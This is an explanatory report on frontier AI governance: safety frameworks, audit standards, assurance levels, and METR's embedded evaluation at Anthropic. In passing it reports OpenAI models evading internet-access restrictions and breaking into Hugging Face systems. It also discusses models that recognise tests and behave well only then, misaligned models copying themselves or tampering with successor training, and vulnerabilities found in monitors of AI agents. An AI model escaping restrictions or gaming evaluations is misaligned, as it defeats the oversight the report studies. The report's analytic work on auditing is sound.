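American states have instead attached legal duties to companies' own safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a developer tests for, the thresholds it uses and what it will do when a model crosses one. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write such a framework, publish it and comply with it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify an acceptable probability for such an incident, and it lets each company choose its own thresholds.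 Because developers can be fined for violating their own frameworks, they have an incentive to make weaker commitments.

Reporting duties are firmer. The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York has opened registration for large developers, which will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

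### The case against writing standards now

Evaluation is a young science, and a standard can preserve its early mistakes. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which within a year moved to a new underlying model and then became able to handle and create images. An audit standard that suited the first version would have been useless by the end of 2023. The paper also notes that until AutoGPT, a program that links several copies of a model together, appeared early that year, people assumed text-only models could not carry out long projects, and no audit had tested whether they could.

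The same thing could happen with current tests. A standard that relied on AISI's hardest cyber range, for example, would have needed a replacement test within a few model versions.

This is a good reason not to write a particular benchmark into law, but it doesn't justify letting developers withhold how they tested. Whatever the benchmark, readers will want to know how many attempts a model had, which tools it used and how many of its successes involved cheating. Standards can require those disclosures now and leave the choice of test to an annex that is updated over time.

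Updating takes time, though, and the European record is bad. The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard took legal effect nearly three and a half years after the request. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. Some of the rules now apply from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028.

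CEN and CENELEC (2025) responded by agreeing to skip the final formal vote on a standard if the public consultation goes well. They will then hold comments from the consultation until the next edition. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary. Skipping the vote will save time, but they will publish some standards with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. This is probably worth accepting for software that changes every few months.

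Speeding up the committee's work would not resolve complaints about who sits on it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the EU's ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The European Commission replied that, in a survey of the committee's experts, more than half represented civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent. It also argued that industry has to take part because the work is highly technical and companies are the main users of the standards.

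The second point is fair. The survey is less reassuring, because the committee's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. An "independent" consultant may have large technology companies as clients, so the campaigners want consultants to disclose their clients. A headcount is also weak evidence of who has time to draft the standards. The EU gives ANEC, the European consumer group for standards, an average of about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, which is very little compared with a large AI company's budget.

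In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of November 25, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. Publishing the names of the experts' employers would be an easy first step.

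Company frameworks have a worse version of this problem because the company writes them alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That may have been a realistic response to competition, but a threshold that can change in response to what rivals do gives the public much less protection.

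Even a well-written threshold loses value once companies aim for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a standard requires a model to refuse 99 percent of the requests on a published list, the easiest way to comply is to train the model on the list. A partial remedy is to keep a second, similar list secret. A model that refuses 99 percent of the public requests and 91 percent of the secret ones has probably learned the public list. But outsiders can't check a secret list for flaws, and its requests tend to leak after a few uses, so somebody has to keep writing new ones.

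### A standing board

Manheim and colleagues want a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to do this kind of upkeep. They argue that writing fixed audit standards is harmful because it produces more and more inconsistent documents that companies ignore. Their models include the boards that set accounting rules and the international agency that oversees nuclear safety, which are independent bodies with a mandate to decide what counts as good practice and to revise it.

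The board would also examine how the company built the model, partly because tests of the finished model may not reveal that someone tampered with its training data. Developers could state before training what they expect a model to be able to do. If it turned out to do much more, that would be a warning even if every score was below its threshold.

For the cyber requirement above, a board could keep the definition of the attacker, replace the ten networks as soon as models could beat them all, and publicly explain why it had changed the limit. That would be much better than waiting three years for a committee.

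There is no evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Act has made a model more dangerous, so the claim that fixed standards do harm is too strong. The two do use incompatible ideas of risk, which supports the complaint about inconsistency. A board would have to issue standards too, and industry could capture it like any other regulator, a danger Manheim and colleagues acknowledge. Boards also don't prevent every failure, since Enron collapsed 28 years after America's accounting board was founded. A board is still the best available answer to the problem of speed, provided it has its own technical staff and can see confidential test results.

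### Procedures that don't reduce harm

A more basic criticism is that all this activity may have little effect on how many people get hurt. Some scholars of AI governance argue that risk management has become a technical routine centred on models. Each company reduces the hazards in its own component, using methods that suit its existing staff and habits, and nobody checks whether these efforts together reduce harm. Harm usually comes from several things going wrong together. After Hurricane Katrina, the United States spent $14.5 billion on flood defences for New Orleans, although weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had contributed to the deaths along with the broken levees.

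These critics would start from the harm and ask who could prevent it most effectively. This is often someone other than the model's developer. A chatbot may refuse every dangerous request in a standard test and still harm a lonely user over months of conversation, and a psychologist or a school may be better placed to notice this than a benchmark designer. The critics would give more of the work to the organisations that use AI, involve outside experts from the beginning, and pay for shared tools with public money.

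The criticism is convincing for harms that depend heavily on circumstances, such as emotional dependence or sexual images made without consent. It is weaker for biological weapons, where the model could be the main new source of risk and a single failure could be disastrous. Skipping the model test for biological weapons would be reckless, even though hospitals also need more beds.

Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. Regulators could check whether a standard is working by comparing developers' test results with the number of real attacks in which criminals used AI, using the incident reports that companies now have to file and reports from victims. If attacks on hospitals kept rising while every developer passed, either the test is missing something or the main weakness is elsewhere, perhaps in hospitals that take months to install security updates.

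## How auditors check a developer's claims

An auditor checks whether a developer follows the standards it says it follows, which people outside the company may not otherwise know. Frontier AI has no settled audit procedure yet, but the main proposals and the first real exercises use roughly the same steps.

### From a claim to a published finding

Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope of the audit and the criteria for judging the company. The announcement is too broad to audit directly, so the auditor splits it into narrower claims that could be proven false. For example, the company might claim that its filter blocks 99 percent of a set of dangerous requests and that the filter runs on every product. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends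 designing assessments this way, to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

A developer may make no claim about the thing most likely to go wrong. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge companies against the law and industry best practice as well as their own claims, and to choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's.

Next, the auditor and the company agree on which systems, staff and documents the auditor can access, and how the auditor will protect secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sensible default in which the company grants every request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it shares with the auditor.

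The auditor then collects evidence such as test results, logs and incident reports, but it is hard to know whether the company has handed over everything relevant. Suppose 2 percent of conversations come through a tool for contractors, where the filter is off. An auditor who reads 200 random conversations from all traffic has about a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one from that tool. If the company supplies only customers' conversations, the chance is zero, however many the auditor reads. A careful auditor therefore starts by listing every route to the model, preferably from billing or network records that the safety team did not compile.

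Auditors then test the model independently. They can repeat the company's tests to look for mistakes and false reporting, and run new tests to check whether the company tuned the model to the original ones. They also have to confirm that the model they are testing is the one in use. One way is to compare the hashes of the two models' weight files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one weight does.

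Interviews help auditors check whether a company works the way its documents describe. An auditor might ask an engineer which employees can switch off a safety filter and when someone last did, then ask the engineer's manager the same questions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, presumably because people are more guarded when their boss is listening.

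Auditors should report on a company's argument as well as its conclusion, because a simple "pass" can hide weak evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, agreed but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed about the risk only because further evidence had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

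The developer then gets a chance to correct factual errors and respond. In this case Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated the changes, so readers could see what the company was fixing. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not examine whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

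Finally, the auditor publishes the audit's scope, reasoning, conclusions and any recommendations. Brundage and colleagues accept that the public may get a summary or a redacted version, provided the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full report.

A published finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when any of them is no longer met. The finding on the weapon claim, for example, might hold for one version of the model, one version of the filter and a named list of products, so it would lapse if the company launched a new contractor tool.

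They also suggest different schedules for different parts of a company. Auditors would examine slow-changing things such as governance and safety culture in depth at regular intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that may change daily. Automated monitoring can easily detect that a filter has been switched off but is unlikely to detect that staff have stopped reporting problems.

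### Why auditors examine the company too

The contractor example resembles a real case. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. A red team testing the public app during those eleven months would have found working filters and missed the gap.

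Security matters for a similar reason. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, so the developer's claim about weapons depends partly on who can access the weights and whether anyone would notice if they were copied.

Companies also use models internally that they have not yet released and may never release. In 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues cite this as the clearest example of a risk that outside testing has largely missed.

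Testing achieves little if managers can ignore the results. Brundage and colleagues warn that safety teams may face pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. An auditor can look for such pressure in a past release by finding out when the worst results arrived, who read them, and whether anyone with the power to delay the launch considered doing so.

An auditor with limited time who covers the whole company has to examine each part less thoroughly. When METR first worked inside Anthropic, in March 2026, one person spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this narrow exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A brief review of every department might have found none. Brundage and colleagues would let individual audits specialise as long as the audits together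 cover everything. This is reasonable, but it works only if somebody keeps track of what no audit has covered.

### What deeper access adds

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, gave an early and detailed account of why auditors need more than a chat window. They distinguish these main types of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this makes possible |
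|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions and jailbreak attempts |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Attacks that use those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to train the model further | Stronger automated attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Tracing faults to their source and choosing better tests |

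An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would alter the chance of a harmful answer, then choose the changes that seem most likely to produce one. An attacker without the weights has to try a prompt, read the reply and guess what to change next.

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it a little further, helps show whether it failed a test because it lacks the ability. If a small amount of training on similar problems lets the model pass, it probably had most of the ability already.

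With outside-the-box access, an auditor can answer questions that can't be settled by prompting the model. For example, if a company claims to have removed dangerous virology papers from its training data, the auditor can search the data for them.

A developer who knows a black-box test, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs, can easily train a model to pass it. Google did not address this when it asserted, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call Google's assertion unsubstantiated. Source code does reveal little about a model, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, but that is no reason to withhold the weights or the training data from auditors.

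The evidence for white-box access is mixed, though. Casper and colleagues expected interpretability to give auditors stronger assurance about what a model knows, but in the later AuditBench experiments, the tools that best exposed planted behaviours did not read activations. For now, being able to fine-tune the model and inspect its training data is probably more useful to an auditor than a diagram of the model's features.

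Developers worry that white-box access could lead to stolen weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on a system that prevents them from copying the weights. In their comparison of techniques, auditors lose only the ability to make a copy under this arrangement.

### Why testing the finished model comes too late

Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Testing periods have ranged from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

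Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally. Long before a tester sees it, a misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model. A model that recognises tests may also behave well in the final test. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that this last problem calls for white-box access.

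Apollo Research has an obvious interest here because it is trying to win this kind of work. In November it announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The argument is still convincing for loss of control, but it is much weaker for misuse by customers, because a test of the finished model with its filters running is the best evidence of what those customers will get. An auditor of the weapon claim would want that test as well as earlier access.

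### Four levels of assurance

Customers can't tell from the word "audited" how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade this. The levels do not rate the company's safety, so an audit at any level could produce a damning report or a clean one.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What remains on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
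| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, largely using information from the company | That this information is accurate and complete | Peak of current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Some company statements, but fewer than at AAL-1 | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | That nobody has organised a careful deception | Not yet feasible |
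| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough evidence to rule out deception that matters | Very little | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues expect higher levels to cost more and take longer. Two recent METR assessments give a rough idea of how long the lower levels take. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days to run a few tests through Anthropic's API. It relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. This fits the description of AAL-1. METR staff then spent eleven weeks on a larger assessment at Anthropic, which is closer to AAL-2, although they were investigating one question rather than the whole company.

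The top two levels are hard because auditors must look for lies as well as mistakes. An auditor who trusts the company can sample its records, but one who doesn't must consider that the records may be fake or that staff may be training another model elsewhere. To rule out these possibilities, the auditor needs evidence the company can't easily fabricate, perhaps including independent readings of its chips' activity.

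### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The larger assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published November 5, 2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build the next, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than safety staff expect, and testing any single model would not reveal this.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Anthropic shared training metrics, computing figures, forecasts for a future model and benchmark scores for internal models, among other things, according to a passage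 quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's central estimate is that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had before.

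The ratio depends heavily on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty in the choice of method, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. The figure of 1.4 also needs explaining. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations: the index may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmark data alone are good evidence that progress has sped up, but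 they are a poor guide to how much.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. The estimate is subjective, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the answer. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That number is a poor measure of the company's progress, because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

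The news coverage left out some of these limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. Progress on less clearly defined work may be slower.

### The dispute over the August report

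In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote there that its central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speedup of more than 2 seemed plausible.

METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times for one leading indicator, and it thought "roughly two" was more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was true, but most readers would have assumed the figure was well below two.

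METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher commenting on her colleagues' work, went further and said she thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

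An outsider with only the public report could not have found the difference in wording, but the correction came nearly four months after July 15. At 1.9 times the old pace, that delay equals about seven months of earlier progress, which is a long time to take to review an early warning.

### What readers can check

Anyone can collect benchmark scores for Anthropic's released models and plot them over time, but Mowshowitz observes that these scores alone could be explained by a single jump with the release of Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less likely. METR never ran those models and had to trust Anthropic's records, so readers have to trust both organizations.

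The evidence behind the overall judgement is even harder to check. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

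The last omission is especially unfortunate because the public cannot examine the analysis behind what may be the most important finding for anyone planning ahead. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up their AI research. This is a legitimate reason, since sharing that information could increase risk. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular deletion. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

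Reports don't always need this much redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redactions were important to its conclusions. Covering that subject probably required fewer commercial secrets.

Readers can at least learn the terms of the November assessment. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bot Mutiny lists both disclosures. Readers who have to rely on METR's judgement need this information, although it does not show that the estimate is wrong.

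Apollo Research argues that an outside party can resolve the conflict between secrecy and trust by reviewing sensitive material and reporting only the conclusion. This works well for a question with a definite answer, such as whether two files of weights are identical. It works less well here because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team was not unanimous. If a second group of evaluators read the same unredacted evidence and arrived at 1.3 instead of 2, the public would learn something important without seeing the redacted material.

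## Who inspects, who pays and what a finding can stop

Anthropic would have to give that second group access, somebody would have to pay them, and they would need the right to publish findings Anthropic disliked. Even then, Anthropic could ignore those findings. An outside finding has force only if the people who make it are independent of the company, free to publish, and able to get somebody with power over the decision to act.

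An inspector can easily meet one of these conditions and fail another. Anthropic's bioweapon filters, for example, did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. Suppose an outside evaluator had noticed this in the first month. If Anthropic paid most of the evaluator's income, the evaluator might have been tempted to call the gap a minor configuration problem. If the evaluator was independent but Anthropic could veto publication, Anthropic could have kept the finding from the public. An evaluator with the right to publish could have caused a scandal, which would probably have got the filters switched on because that is easy to do. A scandal is less likely to make a company delay a flagship model by three months.

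### Four kinds of inspector

| Inspector | Independence | Freedom to publish | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-paid auditor | Weak, because the company is the customer | Depends on the contract | None, unless a law or the company's own rules require the auditor's approval |
| Non-profit evaluator outside the company | Better if it takes no fee, though it still needs the company's permission to see anything | Varies; some companies keep a veto | None |
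| Government tester | No company money, but politicians set its budget and priorities | Officials may keep findings secret | Usually none, because developers submit models voluntarily |
| Embedded evaluator | Depends on who pays; daily contact with staff is a further risk | Varies; METR can publish at Anthropic without a veto | None at Anthropic |

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. The term describes where evaluators work and what they can see, so an embedded evaluator may also be a company-paid auditor or a non-profit.

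In finance, companies also pay their own auditors, but the law requires the audit and a public regulator inspects the auditors. Frontier AI developers can mostly choose whether to have an audit, who does it and what it covers. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client.

Government testers don't have that problem, but they have little power to get access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute could not make Anthropic submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Government testers' priorities also change with the government, as the American shift from safety towards security shows.

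None of the four can normally stop a release, so their influence depends mostly on publication and on whoever reads the findings.

### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit that later published the estimate of Anthropic's research speed. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so outsiders will examine the material and publish their evidence and conclusions. The company compares this to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks.

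The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. METR has to keep the six employees' work separate from that of its other staff.

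Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It argues for withholding the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors, a leak would be damaging, and the architecture seldom matters for judging risk. When it does matter, staff can share it with explicit approval. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents earlier in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

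Anthropic has defined three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one at the highest:

| Level | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic decides a narrow study needs | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | Its findings, without approval, though Anthropic can require it to remove certain kinds of information |
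| 3 (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees, including training and safeguards in operation | The same as at level 2 |

At level 3 Anthropic cannot block a report, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property. Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage belongs to one of those categories. As a safeguard, METR has the right to state publicly what access and information it received, so readers would learn that something was missing, but not necessarily what it was.

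These terms are a clear improvement on earlier ones. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review it had agreed to under the old terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed no conclusions during its review. For the November assessment of research speed, METR had to let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which is also a broader right than the level 3 terms give, so neither publication tests the new terms.

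SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological security, has less access. In July it published a trial review of the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic kept the right to veto or redact the review. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of enabling a catastrophe with known weapons, and a low but quite uncertain risk with novel ones. SecureBio is now reviewing the same part of the August report, and Anthropic will consider wider access after that. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face.

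### Who pays

Accenture is the most awkward of Anthropic's choices of evaluator. In September the consulting firm agreed to embed evaluators who will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work directly, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

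Accenture therefore has two reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. A harsh report might cost it evaluation fees, and it could damage the wider partnership or persuade Accenture's own clients to avoid a product the firm uses heavily. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest as Enron's auditor. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the company and slightly more from consulting for it.

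Anthropic acknowledges the problem and would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including by funding them. A pooled fund would be better than direct payment, provided the companies could not withdraw their contributions after a bad report.

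METR takes no fee from developers, but it accepts free use of their models, which it needs for testing and also uses for research and engineering. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. This funding makes it much harder for any one company to threaten METR's finances, though Anthropic still controls METR's access to its models.

### The five conditions in the open letter

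On September 18, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They want all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators, on five conditions. Anthropic's arrangements meet some of these much better than others:

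| Condition | What the signatories want at a minimum | What Anthropic has arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts; the developer does not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or tie rewards to their findings | METR takes no cash; Accenture has a large commercial relationship with Anthropic |
| Several viewpoints | Organisations with different expertise, free to publish their disagreements | Three evaluators so far, but only METR has the widest access |
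| Transparency | Open methods, findings and terms; direct contact with the board; redactions only for narrow reasons and within a time limit | No veto over METR, but Anthropic decides which passages fit the redaction categories |
| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against hostile lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | METR has its own money, while Accenture depends on Anthropic's |
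| Access | The same as senior staff doing comparable work, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Close to this for METR, but without the models' architecture |

Accenture fails the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic. Excluding model architecture also goes beyond the exceptions in the letter, although the exclusion is defensible. The right to speak to the board may be the most useful demand, because directors, unlike evaluators, can delay a release.

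Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain work and influence if companies agreed. That is a reason to compare their conditions with those in other industries, where rules against conflicts of interest are common. The letter also describes embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and broader research access, so the signatories are not proposing to leave safety to a few insiders.

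The signatories want somebody to standardise and enforce such conditions. They give the example of AEF-1, which sets terms for outside evaluations, and note its early adoption by METR, SecureBio and the research organisation Transluce. A common standard would let readers see quickly whether "independent evaluation" meant level 1 access with a company veto or something closer to METR's position. But AEF-1 is voluntary too, so a developer that dislikes its terms can look for a more accommodating evaluator.

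### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, citing social ties, money, staffing and authority. The critique was written a month before Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement with METR.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw. Even people who aren't corrupt may go easy on a company because they share its assumptions about which dangers are serious, or find it hard to accuse a friend of carelessness. This is usually called cultural capture, and working from the company's office is likely to make it worse.

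METR's published work is the best evidence against capture. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 15. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and they recommended that Anthropic publish four items it had redacted from its own report. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish such criticism, but harsh reports cannot show which questions METR failed to ask because its staff and Anthropic's see the world in similar ways. Evaluators from other backgrounds would help more with that problem than further assurances from METR.

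The financial objection is stronger on free model use than on donations, where the argument is less direct. Free model use has value, and Gyges is right that an evaluator that accepts it is not fully independent, even if it refuses cash. As for donations, METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient tacitly meant the money for METR but admits to having no proof. Anthropic could stop paying Accenture, but it cannot cancel a grant that RAND has made.

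The staffing numbers favour Gyges. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. If METR sent six people to each of the six companies that have signed the White House accord on AI safety, it would need 36, more than its entire staff. Small teams can find individual problems. In October, for example, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had taken three weeks to find several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. But small teams cannot watch thousands of people make decisions, so a company could keep a serious problem from them by not mentioning it.

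Gyges's last objection is that METR has no authority, because Anthropic could expel it at any time. The October terms partly answer this, since Anthropic has given up its veto over publication and expelling METR would be a public signal that something was wrong. However, the terms cover access and publication, not decisions. Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision is fair about METR's access but misleading about its power, because a bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only describe what it sees.

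Another way to guard against capture is to let other scientists judge the evaluators' work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they could assess its scientific judgements for themselves. It would then be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator, because outsiders could see when a report had little evidence behind it. Cotra adds that companies' claims about loss of control are still too vague to verify. For now, she would have evaluators investigate the important questions rather than judge whether a company's safety argument is right.

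This is convincing, but it depends on the company's cooperation. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published its estimate of Anthropic's research speed without most of the evidence it had found most informative. Redaction therefore weakens the public's understanding of a result and also removes the material that would let outsiders detect a captured evaluator.

### What companies do with the findings

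If evaluators cannot block anything, it matters a great deal whether companies fix the problems they report. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, studies this systematically. Its four researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings and looked for public evidence of a response.

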